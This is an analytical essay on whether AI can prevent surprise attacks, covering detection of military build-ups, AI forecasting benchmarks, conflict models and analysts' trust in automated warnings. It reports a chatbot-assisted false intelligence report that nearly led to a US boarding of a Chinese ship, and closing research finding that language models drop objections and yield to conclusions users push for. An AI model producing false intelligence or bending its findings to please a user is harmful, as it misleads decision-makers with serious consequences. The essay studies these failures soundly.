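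| US and Israel on Iran, February 2026 | Radar and public AI-labelled images | Build-up over several weeks | War possible, date unknown | Drills; leader left exposed | Strategic in effect |
| Iran on Hormuz shipping, March 2026 | US satellites, Maven and other AI | Public drill; years of war games | Closure unlikely or manageable, reportedly | Mine-laying boats destroyed | Strategic, or a failure to prepare |

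Large build-ups seem harder to hide than they used to be. Russia and the United States moved tens of thousands of people and heavy equipment over long distances, and outsiders tracked them with tools that only great powers had a generation ago. CSIS's *The Challenge of Military Surprise in an Open World* similarly concludes that surprise has become difficult to achieve but is not obsolete.

Distance matters as well as size, because a satellite has much less to detect when an attacker starts close to its target or already has troops nearby for another reason. Hamas sent thousands of men across the border, about as many as a large brigade, but they already lived within a few kilometres of the fence and needed no trains, fuel depots or field hospitals to get there. Ukraine's brigades also had only a short way to go into Kursk.

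Disguised weapons are even harder to detect because of the base-rate problem described earlier. If five lorries among hundreds of thousands carried hidden drones, even an accurate scanner would raise far more false alarms than correct ones. AI could improve these odds by linking rental records, border crossings and phone data, though the SBU had a year and a half to make its lorries look ordinary.

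### Better intelligence for the attacker

An attacker needs to know when the defender is weak, and AI can help it find out as much as it can help the defender see an attack coming. Israel located Iran's commanders, the United States learned Maduro's routine, and Ukraine knew where Russia parked its bombers. Even Hamas's plan included the positions of Israeli bases and communications centres near Gaza. In each case, good intelligence allowed a smaller or faster operation, which gave the defender less to notice.

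Israel's campaign against Hezbollah in 2024 is an extreme example. In September, thousands of pagers that Israel had sabotaged exploded almost simultaneously, and within weeks Israel had killed most of Hezbollah's senior leaders. According to Jones and Pinfold, former officers of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, said the pager plot took about a decade to prepare. CSIS attributes the campaign's success to nearly 20 years of preparing targets. Hamas had surprised the same intelligence services a year earlier, so a state can have excellent intelligence for its own attacks and still have poor warning of an enemy's.

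This is partly because an attacker can choose one target, study it for years and wait for the right day, while a defender has to guess which of many enemies will act, and how. AI that finds people and weapons quickly may therefore help a well-prepared attacker more than a defender who still has to interpret the other side's intentions.

But better intelligence does not guarantee a good plan. Russia had agents throughout Ukraine's government and security services in 2022, yet Putin apparently heard what he wanted to hear. Moscow expected only a tenth of Ukrainians to fight, according to Russian estimates that a Western service obtained, and its troops packed dress uniforms for a parade. In 2026 the United States could find thousands of Iranian targets but seems to have misjudged how Iran would respond to losing them.

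### Limits of the evidence

This list includes only attacks that happened, so it has the selection bias described earlier. Russia's build-up in spring 2021 could have been preparation for an attack that Putin abandoned once others had seen it coming. After Biden telephoned Putin and offered a summit, the Russian army announced that its exercises were over. The offer may have deterred Putin for a while, or he may only have been rehearsing.

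Three visible build-ups are also too few to establish how often observers detect one. If observers missed half of all large build-ups, they would still detect three in a row one time in eight. The cases are not independent either, because Israel appears as both victim and attacker, and Ukraine and Russia spent years studying each other's methods.

Much of the evidence comes from interested parties. MizarVision advertises its successes, the SBU has reasons to exaggerate the damage it did, and Israel's army and Shin Bet investigated themselves. In October 2026 Israel still had no state commission of inquiry like the one that followed the 1973 war, and government critics warned that evidence could be lost if it waited longer, according to Helm (2026), in *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?*.

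The effect of AI is the hardest to isolate. Governments disclose how many targets they struck far more readily than the warnings their software gave or missed. To measure what AI adds, researchers would need to compare its daily assessments with those of analysts working without it, including on every day when no attack occurred. No government has published such a comparison for any of these wars.

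## Whether AI can predict a decision to attack

In most of the wars since 2022, the defender or its allies saw the preparations but still disagreed about what they meant. The second premise is that visible preparations reveal intentions, so better analysis would settle such disagreements. This is more plausible than it was a year ago, because AI now forecasts ordinary world events about as well as very good human forecasters. But attacks are unusual events to forecast, because the people responsible may not have decided yet and often want to mislead the forecaster.

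### Capability, intention and decision

A capability is what a force could do if its leaders ordered it to. An intention is what a leader wants to do, usually under some condition, such as attacking if talks fail. A decision is a commitment to act. Capabilities leave physical traces that satellites can photograph. Intentions leave traces only in conversations and documents, and only if the leader shares them. A decision may leave no trace except an order, which the leader can withdraw until the first shot is fired.

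Leaders often prepare for an attack so that they can put off deciding whether to launch it. A leader who moves 100,000 troops to a border gains the option of invading but may not know whether he will use it. Until he decides, there is no decision to detect, and even a spy listening in his office would learn only that he was undecided.

A bluff raises a similar problem. The bluffer wants concessions without a war, and he will get them only if his forces look just as they would before a real attack. Even he may not know what he will do if the other side refuses, since that may depend on how it refuses and who is advising him at the time.

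The timing of an attack can be just as unsettled. In February 2026 the United States and Israel changed the timing of their opening strikes on Iran after learning when Iran's leaders would meet. An analyst in Tehran could not have discovered the final hour much earlier, because the two governments had not yet chosen it.

Preparations are still evidence. But even an excellent forecaster can offer only a probability until the leader decides, and sometimes after that too.

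### Brenner's argument

*Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* (2026), an article by Joel Brenner in *International Security*, makes the most developed case that AI will not end surprise. Brenner, a former inspector general of the National Security Agency now at MIT, summarised it in *Myth of the AI Oracle*. He first argues that AI systems often lack the data that matter, even when they have too much of everything else. North Korea, for example, remains hard to spy on. Laws limit what agencies may collect, and classification rules keep one agency's secrets out of another's software. Opponents also plant false information, which AI has made easier to produce.

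Brenner next argues that a model trained on the past will predict more of the same. Developers can add synthetic data, which an algorithm generates to resemble real data, but these data also copy historical patterns. His example is the failure over Cuba in 1962 described earlier, when CIA analysts had no U-2 photographs for 38 days and relied on precedent.

AI might have helped with one part of that failure, the gap in reconnaissance flights. A good system might have shown the White House how much its confidence should fall with each week without a flight, though it could not have analysed photographs that no aircraft had taken. The analysts' reliance on precedent was a matter of judgement, and John McCone, the CIA's director, judged better. He suspected missiles because the Soviet Union was installing air defences in Cuba, and he thought they must be protecting something valuable. A system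 that based its predictions only on past Soviet deployments would have reached the same conclusion as the analysts.

Brenner also argues that AI cannot change the minds of people who refuse to reconsider. He compares the certainty of Israel's military intelligence chief in 1973 with President Trump's certainty in 2026 that Iran's government would collapse before it could close the Strait of Hormuz. Each man would have had to give up his certainty to accept a correct forecast.

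Brenner expects no single machine to settle such arguments. Agencies and companies already run competing systems, and adversaries have their own, so the outputs will conflict. If all of a government's systems agreed, he thinks surprise would become more likely. He doesn't explain why in his summary, but that government would have less reason to prepare for other possibilities.

His last premise would hold even with perfect data, because the same situation can develop in several ways. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz, who described the "butterfly effect", concluded for this reason that precise forecasts of the distant future were probably impossible. Politics is harder to forecast than weather because people react to predictions. A state that expects an attack may mobilise, and that may stop the attack or hasten it.

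Brenner wants governments to adopt AI as fast as they can and accepts that it will improve short-term political forecasting. But he disagrees with anyone who expects it to eliminate surprise or replace human judgement.

### AI against the best human forecasters

Researchers usually score forecasts of yes-or-no questions with the Brier score,

*B* = (*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster averages 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. If a leader is truly as likely to attack as not, 50% is the best possible forecast, and it scores the same as ignorance.

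*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (Lu, July 2025) tested language models on 464 questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events. The best models had better Brier scores than the human crowd but did significantly worse than superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. Specialised systems have since closed most of that gap.

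The clearest comparison with superforecasters comes from ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. ForecastBench generates its "dataset" questions automatically from records such as share prices and counts of violent incidents, and takes its "market" questions from forecasting platforms and prediction markets. More of the market questions need judgement about something that has not happened before. ForecastBench converts the Brier score, *B*, to an index on which, as Epoch AI explains, 100% is perfect and 50% is an uninformed guess. Before any adjustment for difficulty, the formula is 100 × (1 − √*B*).

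In April 2026 superforecasters still led the best AI on market questions by 80.3% to 75.8%, equivalent to Brier scores of about 0.039 and 0.059 (lower is better), according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. By July a system from the company Cassi AI had become the first AI to score above the median superforecaster forecast on these questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. In the overall ranking, the institute found no statistically significant difference between superforecasters and the systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and filters it. Several models then make forecasts, and another model examines their reasoning and produces the final number.

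The human forecasts in this comparison are out of date. Superforecasters made them in 2024, on different questions, and the institute adjusts statistically for the questions' difficulty to compare them with today's AI. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* calls this a "frozen human baseline". The company sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment also objects that the 2024 forecasters worked alone and in a hurry, whereas superforecasters do best in teams.

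Tournaments on Metaculus avoid the problem, because people and AI systems, known as bots, forecast the same questions in the same season, and the bots cannot see the human forecasts. In the spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots forecast 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them. Metaculus then compared the professionals' combined forecast with that of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores for every season with such a comparison:

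| Season | Bot team's score against professionals | Statistically clear human win |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

A score of zero means the teams did equally well. The scale is logarithmic, so −20 means the bots gave the eventual outcome about four-fifths of the probability that the professionals gave it. By summer 2026 the difference was well under 1%. Individual professionals kept more of an advantage. Nine of the ten beat every bot in the spring, but only four did in the summer.

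In the spring results, the bots beat the professionals on numerical questions but lost on yes-or-no and multiple-choice ones. The samples were small, but questions about an attack are usually yes-or-no.

AI has also done well in the Metaculus Cup, where anyone can compete. The spring 2026 cup had about fifty questions, including whether the United States would attack Iran. People took the top two places, and a bot from the company Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. On 20 August, bots held five of the top ten places in the summer cup, including first place, as de Neufville (2026) reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines*.

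A year earlier, De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, thought language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He now thinks judgement matters less than he used to believe, because people often use it as a shortcut when full research would take too long. An AI system can do a week of his research in half an hour and work out a historical base rate for almost every part of a question. He still finds that the systems are sometimes overconfident and make mistakes with probability, but human forecasters have the same faults.

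### Forecasting wars

Dedicated conflict models have a longer but more modest record than chatbots. The Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University, uses machine learning to forecast deaths in armed conflict up to three years ahead. It draws on data about past violence, economic conditions, climate, geography and political institutions. PRIO (2025) reports that VIEWS correctly identified six of the ten deadliest countries in 2023 and seven in 2024.

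That record mainly shows how persistent wars are. In December 2025 VIEWS forecast the most battle deaths in 2026 for Ukraine, followed by Israel and the Palestinian territories and then Sudan, all of which were already at war. Iran was not in its top ten, and the United States and Israel attacked it about two months later. The forecast was useful for an aid agency deciding where to send supplies, but Iran's government could not have used it to anticipate the attack.

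A contest that PRIO organised had a similar result. Researchers from 13 institutions submitted forecasts of conflict deaths for July 2024 to June 2025. As of February 2025, according to PRIO, the organisers' own benchmark, Conflictology, was ahead of more elaborate models. Conflictology treats the recent record of deaths in a place as the range of what could happen next.

Models that rely on recent violence can also predict violence over too wide an area. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) gives an example from the Kenya–Somalia border in the first half of 2023. VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 map squares, but only seven squares reached that level. A rival model, which looks for similar patterns in past conflicts, predicted eight such squares. This is only one example, but it shows that a forecast can be right about the region and still produce many false alarms within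 it.

The contest asked for a range of possible death tolls with probabilities instead of a single expected number. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* describes such forecasts as still rare in early-warning systems. Governments need them to anticipate surprise attacks, because a forecast that ten people will probably die next month doesn't show whether there is also a small chance of a thousand deaths.

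Balakrishnan and colleagues mention two AI systems that reportedly predicted attacks. Raven Sentry, an American military tool, forecast Taliban attacks in Afghanistan, and a system from the company Rhombus Power predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The Taliban attacked often enough to give a model plenty of examples. The Ukraine prediction is harder to assess, because one success means little without knowing which other invasions the system predicted and how many of them happened.

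The 2026 war with Iran provided a more open test. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) chose 11 moments around the start of the war, gave five language models news reports published before each one, and asked for probabilities on 42 questions. The war began after the models' training data ended, so they could not have memorised the outcome.

Given evidence up to 27 February, the day before the attack, the models rated strikes as likely but differed on diplomacy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave diplomacy a low chance on the grounds that the American force had grown too large to withdraw without a loss of credibility. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash gave more weight to reports of progress at the talks in Geneva and treated the build-up mainly as leverage. French and American officials had split in much the same way over Russia's troops in 2022. The wording of the question also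 affected the forecasts. When Li and colleagues asked how the crisis would end, all the models predicted a fairly quick settlement and treated the build-up as pressure for a deal.

Li and colleagues scored the answers on a scale where 1 is perfect and answering 50% every time earns 0.5. The models averaged 0.79 on economic effects, such as changes in gas prices, but 0.67 on leaders' political signals and on whether the war would cross new thresholds. They averaged 0.71 on the three questions for 27 February. One of these revealed part of the answer because it included the phrase "the announcement of Operation Epic Fury", the American name for the campaign.

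A larger weakness is that the test covers only one crisis, which ended in war. A model that predicted war after every build-up would have done well. To find out whether a model can tell preparations for an attack from a bluff, researchers would have to include crises that ended without an attack, such as Iraq's movement of troops towards Kuwait in 1994.

Dates were even harder to predict. On 23 February, traders on the prediction market Polymarket put the chance of an American strike on Iran by 27 February at 13%, according to bne IntelliNews' *Polymarket traders put chance of US strike on Iran in 24 hours* (2026). That was sensible, since the strike came on 28 February, but it meant only a few per cent for any one day. On 25 February, the Jerusalem Post asked four chatbots for the date. *xAI's Grok accurately predicts Feb 28 US-Israel strikes on Iran* (Çıtak, 2026) reported that Grok's answer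 was 28 February, ChatGPT's 3 March, Gemini's 4 to 6 March and Claude's 7 or 8 March. Together these answers covered seven of the nine days from 28 February to 8 March, so it is not very impressive that one was right.

### From ordinary questions to secret attacks

High scores on ordinary questions do not guarantee useful warnings of rare events. Suppose a forecaster answers 100 questions about possible attacks, of which one happens, and assigns each a probability of 1%. Its average Brier score is 0.0099, or about 90% on the unadjusted index, even though it gave no warning of the attack. A second forecaster assigns 40% to the real attack and 1% to the others. Its warning is far more useful, but its index is only about 94%, and the entire improvement comes from one question. A government would need many years of forecasts, or forecasts for many countries, to learn which system to trust.

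Secrecy removes some of the material that forecasting systems rely on. De Neufville describes Preseen's system reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic and checking Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. Neither the election board nor the Vatican was trying to fool forecasters. A government's own system might make up for the missing material by reading intercepts and agents' reports as well as the news, but no government has published a test of such a system.

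Prediction markets are another source that secrecy weakens. Good Judgment quotes the ForecastBench team's finding that an older model, GPT-4.5, largely copied market prices when its prompt included them, with a correlation of 0.994 between its forecasts and the prices. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) analyzed results up to August 2026 and found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had reliably beaten the market price it received. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Matching a good price independently is an achievement, but the price of a bet on a secret attack mostly reflects what outsiders believe, so a system that matched it would predict the attack no better than they do.

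Forecasters also struggle when events break with the past. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous math problems, that year. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists this among their repeated underestimates of AI progress. A surprise attack often breaks with the past too, and planners may choose it for that reason.

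The reactions that Brenner describes create a further difficulty. A leader who hears that an attack is 30% likely will want to know whether mobilising would raise or lower that probability, which is a conditional question. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and experts he consulted still thought AI was worse than top superforecasters.

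Historical data can also mislead an AI system about the effect of mobilising. States mobilise when they already fear an attack, so mobilisation and war tend to occur together even if mobilising prevents some wars. The institute is using *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game, to separate causation from correlation. Researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens. They can't do this with a real crisis, but the results might show whether AI handles causal questions worse than ordinary ones.

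### Oracle or improvement

Most of Brenner's premises apply to people as much as to machines. Human analysts also lack data on North Korea, relied too much on precedent in 1962, and cannot see a future that is not yet determined. Closed minds are mainly a human problem, and AI may have an advantage here because a model has no career or election to protect. In the Iran test, several models did not follow the obvious precedent of June 2025. They predicted that Iran would retaliate more strongly this time, on the grounds that its leaders had already survived one attack. On 1 March one of them, Qwen, also predicted that a government fighting for survival would disrupt the Strait of Hormuz even if doing so hurt its own exports. American officials had reportedly underestimated this possibility, but Iran had begun attacking tankers by the time Qwen made its prediction, which made the conclusion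 easier to reach.

Two of Brenner's worries apply more to AI than to human advisers. First, he expects advanced systems to hold a point of view and defend it very persuasively, and "a machine with a point of view can be surprised." A persuasive human adviser can mislead one president, but one model could give the same mistaken advice to every ministry in a government and in its allies' governments, which would remove the disagreement that sometimes exposes a mistake. Second, he worries about deliberate deception by adversaries' AI, which could feed the same false picture to many systems at once.

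Brenner therefore shows that AI will not predict attacks infallibly, but not that it will fail to reduce surprise. AI should be compared with present practice, in which experienced services with nearly the same evidence reached opposite conclusions about Ukraine. Even modestly better probability estimates could matter, because governments can take precautions without being sure of an attack. If a precaution costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L* in an attack, it is worth taking when the probability of attack is greater than *C*/*L*. Suppose an attack would do $5 billion of damage that either of two measures could prevent. Moving a brigade costs $100 million, so it is worthwhile if the probability is above 2%. A national mobilisation costs $2 billion, so it is worthwhile only above 40%. A system that correctly raised its estimate from 1% to 10% would justify moving the brigade but not mobilising.

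AI forecasting can probably help soonest with small precautions, such as deploying an extra brigade. It is also cheap enough to run every day on countries that intelligence services seldom study, where Balakrishnan and colleagues think it could be especially valuable. But a determined attacker might still overcome one extra brigade, and the measures that would stop him usually require much more confidence that an attack is coming. For large surprise attacks to become rare, AI estimates of the probability of attack would have to rise above the threshold for mobilisation before most real attacks and stay below it during most bluffs and exercises. The forecasting results of 2026 make that more plausible than it was in 2025, but no published test has measured it.

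## Too many alerts and too much trust in machines

The third premise is that leaders act on a warning soon enough and on a large enough scale. Most warnings reach leaders through analysts, who have to pick out the important alerts and decide how much to trust the software that produced them. Analysts can fail by ignoring a true alert or accepting a false one.

### From sorting to judging

Software now does much of the sorting that analysts used to do, but it also finds more material that someone has to judge. Suppose ten analysts each spend six hours a day sorting and two hours judging the items that matter. At half an hour per item, the team judges 40 items a day. If software takes over all the sorting, the team can judge 160 in the same eight hours. But the software also scans material that nobody used to open, and it flags 400 items a day. The analysts must either leave 240 of them unread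 or cut the time spent on each item from 30 minutes to 12.

Programs can do some of the judging too, and the NGA already circulates reports that software wrote, but this gives readers more reports to reconcile. If one program labels a column of lorries a supply convoy and another labels it part of an exercise, a person still has to choose between the labels, often without knowing why they differ.

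*Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence* (Warren, Menthe and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study for the US Air Force, looks at how analysts combine information from different sources to find and track targets. It advises the Air Force to take complaints of "tool fatigue" seriously, adopt fewer AI tools and prefer those that fit the way analysts already work. It also warns that analysts may lose skills they no longer practise.

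Cybersecurity teams have dealt with large numbers of automated alerts for years. *As AI adoption grows, more security alerts are ignored* (Davison, 2026) reports on a survey by the security company Prophet Security. The survey is weak evidence because the company sells AI for investigating alerts, and a rise in attacks could explain both the growth in AI adoption and the increase in ignored alerts.

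In *Judgment Under Tempo*, Edmondson, a US naval intelligence analyst, argues that digital platforms make deep understanding and restraint harder to sustain because they reward speed and easily read products. Managers could easily miss the damage because it rarely appears as an immediate error.

Overload can also make analysts too trusting. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review by the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, who found that people are especially likely to skip independent checks of automated advice when they have a lot else to think about. An analyst with 400 flags to clear may therefore ignore some and accept others without checking them.

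### What an alert is worth

Suppose there is a 1% chance of an attack in any month. A warning system catches 90% of attacks, but it also raises an alert in 5% of the months without one. Over 1,000 months there would be about 10 attacks, of which the system would catch 9. It would also raise false alerts in about 50 of the 990 quiet months. The chance of an attack after an alert is therefore

9 / (9 + 49.5) ≈ 15%,

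and false alerts outnumber true ones by more than five to one.

An alert that raises the estimated risk from 1% to 15% is still valuable. A month without an alert is informative too, because it lowers the estimate to about 0.1%. But the example assumes a very dangerous neighbour, since 1% a month adds up to about 11% a year. If the monthly risk were 0.1%, an alert from the same system would raise the estimate to less than 2%.

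As in object detection, lowering the alert threshold means fewer missed attacks but more false alarms. The table shows invented but realistic figures for one system at three thresholds, over 1,000 months in which 10 attacks occur.

| Setting | Attacks caught | False-alarm rate | False alerts | Attacks missed | Chance of attack after an alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 98% | 20% | 198 | 0.2 | 5% |
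| Middle | 90% | 5% | 50 | 1 | 15% |
| Strict | 64% | 0.5% | 5 | 3.6 | 56% |

The sensitive setting misses almost nothing but produces a false alarm about every five months, and leaders would soon stop taking its alerts seriously. Leaders could justify drastic action on an alert from the strict setting, but it would miss more than a third of attacks. A government can use both, with the sensitive setting triggering minor precautions and the strict one triggering major measures. Only better data or better analysis would reduce both false alarms and missed attacks.

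### What to do at 15%

In the earlier example, the threshold was 2% for moving a brigade and 40% for a national mobilisation, so a 15% warning justifies moving the brigade but not a national mobilisation.

A 15% probability of attack also justifies checking the alert, which is usually less harmful than mobilising or ignoring it. Suppose analysts consult a second source that is just as accurate and whose errors are independent of the first's. If that source also indicates an attack, the probability rises to about 77%, enough to mobilise. If it doesn't, the probability falls to about 2%. While they wait, commanders can take precautions that are easy to undo: cancelling leave, testing communications, moving aircraft into shelters and postponing any exercise that would take troops away from the border.

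Even a small precaution can be dangerous if the other side misreads it. RSIS's *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary by Dennis Phua for a Singapore research school, argues that AI speeds up detection much more than interpretation, so governments may receive warnings before they understand them. When China held exercises around Taiwan in May 2024, other governments could quickly see the ships and aircraft, but the exercises might have been a political signal, coercion or preparation for war. Governments often take precautions before they settle such questions. An opponent may then mistake extra surveillance for a search for targets, or talks with allies for the formation of a hostile coalition, and react accordingly.

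Phua proposes four questions to ask before acting on an AI-enabled warning. Can others see the response? Can the government reverse it if the assessment changes? Does it create commitments that are hard to unwind? Does it narrow later options before anyone is confident of what is happening? Extra satellite passes raise little concern on any of these points. A deployed brigade is fairly easy to withdraw, but the neighbouring state will see it arrive. A public accusation requires almost no spending, but it may be the hardest step to take back. Comparing the cost of a precaution with the expected loss leaves out the chance that the precaution will provoke the attack.

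Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that faster detection could give leaders more time to think. A government that detects a build-up two days sooner gains two days for deliberation, unless its procedures call for a visible response as soon as the alert arrives. Phua proposes that those procedures separate internal alerts and reversible steps from troop movements, public statements and promises to allies. He presents no test of this idea, but it would take little to adopt.

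### Experiments on trust in AI advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Its opposite, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024) tested both with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

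Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's, judging by features of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds and could not see the whole aircraft clearly. In most of these rounds, they then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers attributed the advice to either an AI or a human analyst and described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. The researchers also randomized whether the advice was correct.

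Participants least familiar with AI had a 19% chance of switching their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 29% for people with moderate familiarity and fell to 22% for the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they know. Switching also depended on confidence in the task. People who had failed every practice round switched after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores.

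These figures measure reliance on AI, which is not always a mistake. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, or 53%, when guessing would have given about 50%. Someone who cannot do the task has good reason to follow a well-tested adviser. Knowing more about AI seems to have helped people judge when to follow its advice. Among participants with little confidence in their own ability, the accuracy of these judgments rose with AI background, from about 50% to nearly 70%.

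Future officers did better on the same task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point, tested in 2025, with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. Counting only rounds in which the AI was wrong, and adjusting for differences such as practice scores, the figures were 8.3% and 18.2%. The cadets also considered how well tested the AI was, switching 8.5% of the time when it was well tested and 4.6% when it was still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between the two.

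Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice 44.4% of the time and the public 45.1%, which would make algorithm aversion far more common than automation bias. The cadet figure is doubtful because it seems to be based on too many rounds. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, and they report 516 for cadets. But 236 cadets played five easier rounds each, with AI advice in four of nine conditions, so there should have been only about 524 rounds with AI advice of any kind. The AI should have contradicted the cadets in only about half of those. The 44.4% therefore probably includes many rounds in which the cadet was already right and had no reason to switch.

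West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, but the study cannot show that this teaching caused the difference. The cadets were also much better at the task, volunteered for the survey and took it three years after the public did. Neither experiment tested whether people notice a danger that the system has missed. That matters for warning because even at the middle setting in the table, one attack in ten comes without an alert.

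Better AI may make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The more accurate system can still be safer. If a system is wrong 1% of the time and nobody checks it, 1% of the final results are wrong, compared with 5% for a system that is wrong 10% of the time and has half its errors caught. But each error the more accurate system makes is more likely to reach a leader unchallenged.

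### The report on the Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). An analyst had used a chatbot to assess intelligence on the cargo, according to *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (Geo News, 2026). The report was entirely false, but when officials discovered the error, American forces were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were already in the air. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) quotes one source who thought the incident had "almost started a war".

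Keating calls this an apparent textbook case of automation bias, but adds that nobody has published exactly how the analyst used the AI or how officials found the mistake. The analyst may have trusted the chatbot too much. The officers who planned the boarding may not have known that a chatbot was involved, in which case they trusted a colleague rather than a machine. Martin's *AI and Expertise* describes intelligence as a delegation, in which leaders rely on a service to observe the world and make sense of it for them. An analyst who uses a chatbot delegates part of that work again, and the leader may never find out.

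Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question or explain where their data came from. AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see the source. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues that chatbots' fluent prose increases the risk of over-trust. The aircraft experiments gave people a simple recommendation, so the results may understate how persuasive a well-written paragraph is.

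Overreliance on a machine can stem from commanders' decisions rather than the operator's. Keating cites a report in *+972 Magazine* that Israeli personnel in Gaza often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system for identifying suspected Hamas members that was wrong up to 10% of the time. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably incorrect, and that the system's use reflected how much uncertainty commanders were willing to accept. If they are right, training operators to be more sceptical would have changed little, because commanders had set the standard.

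### Rejecting a sound warning

In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and that the crew, under extreme stress, overruled it. A rule to trust the machine would have helped then, but it would have done harm in 2003, when failures in the Patriot air defence system's automated identification and tracking contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn partly blame those accidents on an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

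Whole organisations can also reject useful tools. SCSP and ASPI's *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024) reported that managers of analysts had banned generative AI or restricted it to narrow uses such as summarising documents. Those rules were a reasonable precaution with the models of the time, but an intelligence service that kept them now would give up a good deal of forecasting ability.

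Horowitz expects people to overrate a technology when it is new, then underrate it after disappointments, even as it improves. A warning system could go through this cycle several times. Leaders may discount it after a few false alarms, just as its developers fix the fault, then trust it too much after one famous success.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to give leaders a probability instead of an alarm. The probability has to be calibrated, so that attacks follow about 15% of warnings that give a 15% chance. The cadets' response to information about testing suggests that trained people can use such information. But calibration, like forecasting skill, is hard to check for rare events. The system in the worked example would give about seven alerts in ten years on one border, and perhaps one would be real, so developers could also test it on more common events, such as border clashes.

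Source tracing lets a reader follow a claim back to the original photograph or intercept and see how old that source is. On the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, an American strike on a school in Minab killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Keating attributes the strike to data in the Maven system that were probably outdated, and says Palantir has since upgraded Maven to recheck its underlying intelligence before making recommendations. In 1973, tracing could also have shown American and Israeli analysts that they were repeating each other's judgement.

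Tracing a claim to its source helps only if people check the source. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggested labels. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises related research showing that explanations can increase over-reliance, and that they reduce it only when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A dated photograph beside each claim is therefore likely to help more than a page of the AI's reasoning.

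The same summary reports that people rely less on AI when they have to give their own answer before seeing the AI's. Both aircraft experiments used this safeguard, so they probably understate over-trust among analysts who see the AI's answer first. The safeguard takes too long to apply to 400 flags a day, but it suits the few judgements that might lead to a mobilisation or a boarding.

Training can expose people to the machine's mistakes. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an automated adviser. Those who had experienced its failures in training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, though still not completely. Warren and colleagues think analysts can learn to anticipate an AI system's errors if they know the limits of its training data.

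There is less evidence for independent teams and organised dissent. Israel had a unit for challenging accepted views, and its four warnings in 2023 changed nothing. AI makes a second opinion easy to get, but a model asked to dissent may drop its objection when pressed. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested fourteen leading language models on artificial data with known answers and found that the models most likely to be right under neutral conditions were often the most easily swayed when someone pushed for a particular conclusion. A minister who asks for evidence that a neighbouring state is bluffing might therefore get it from the most capable model available.

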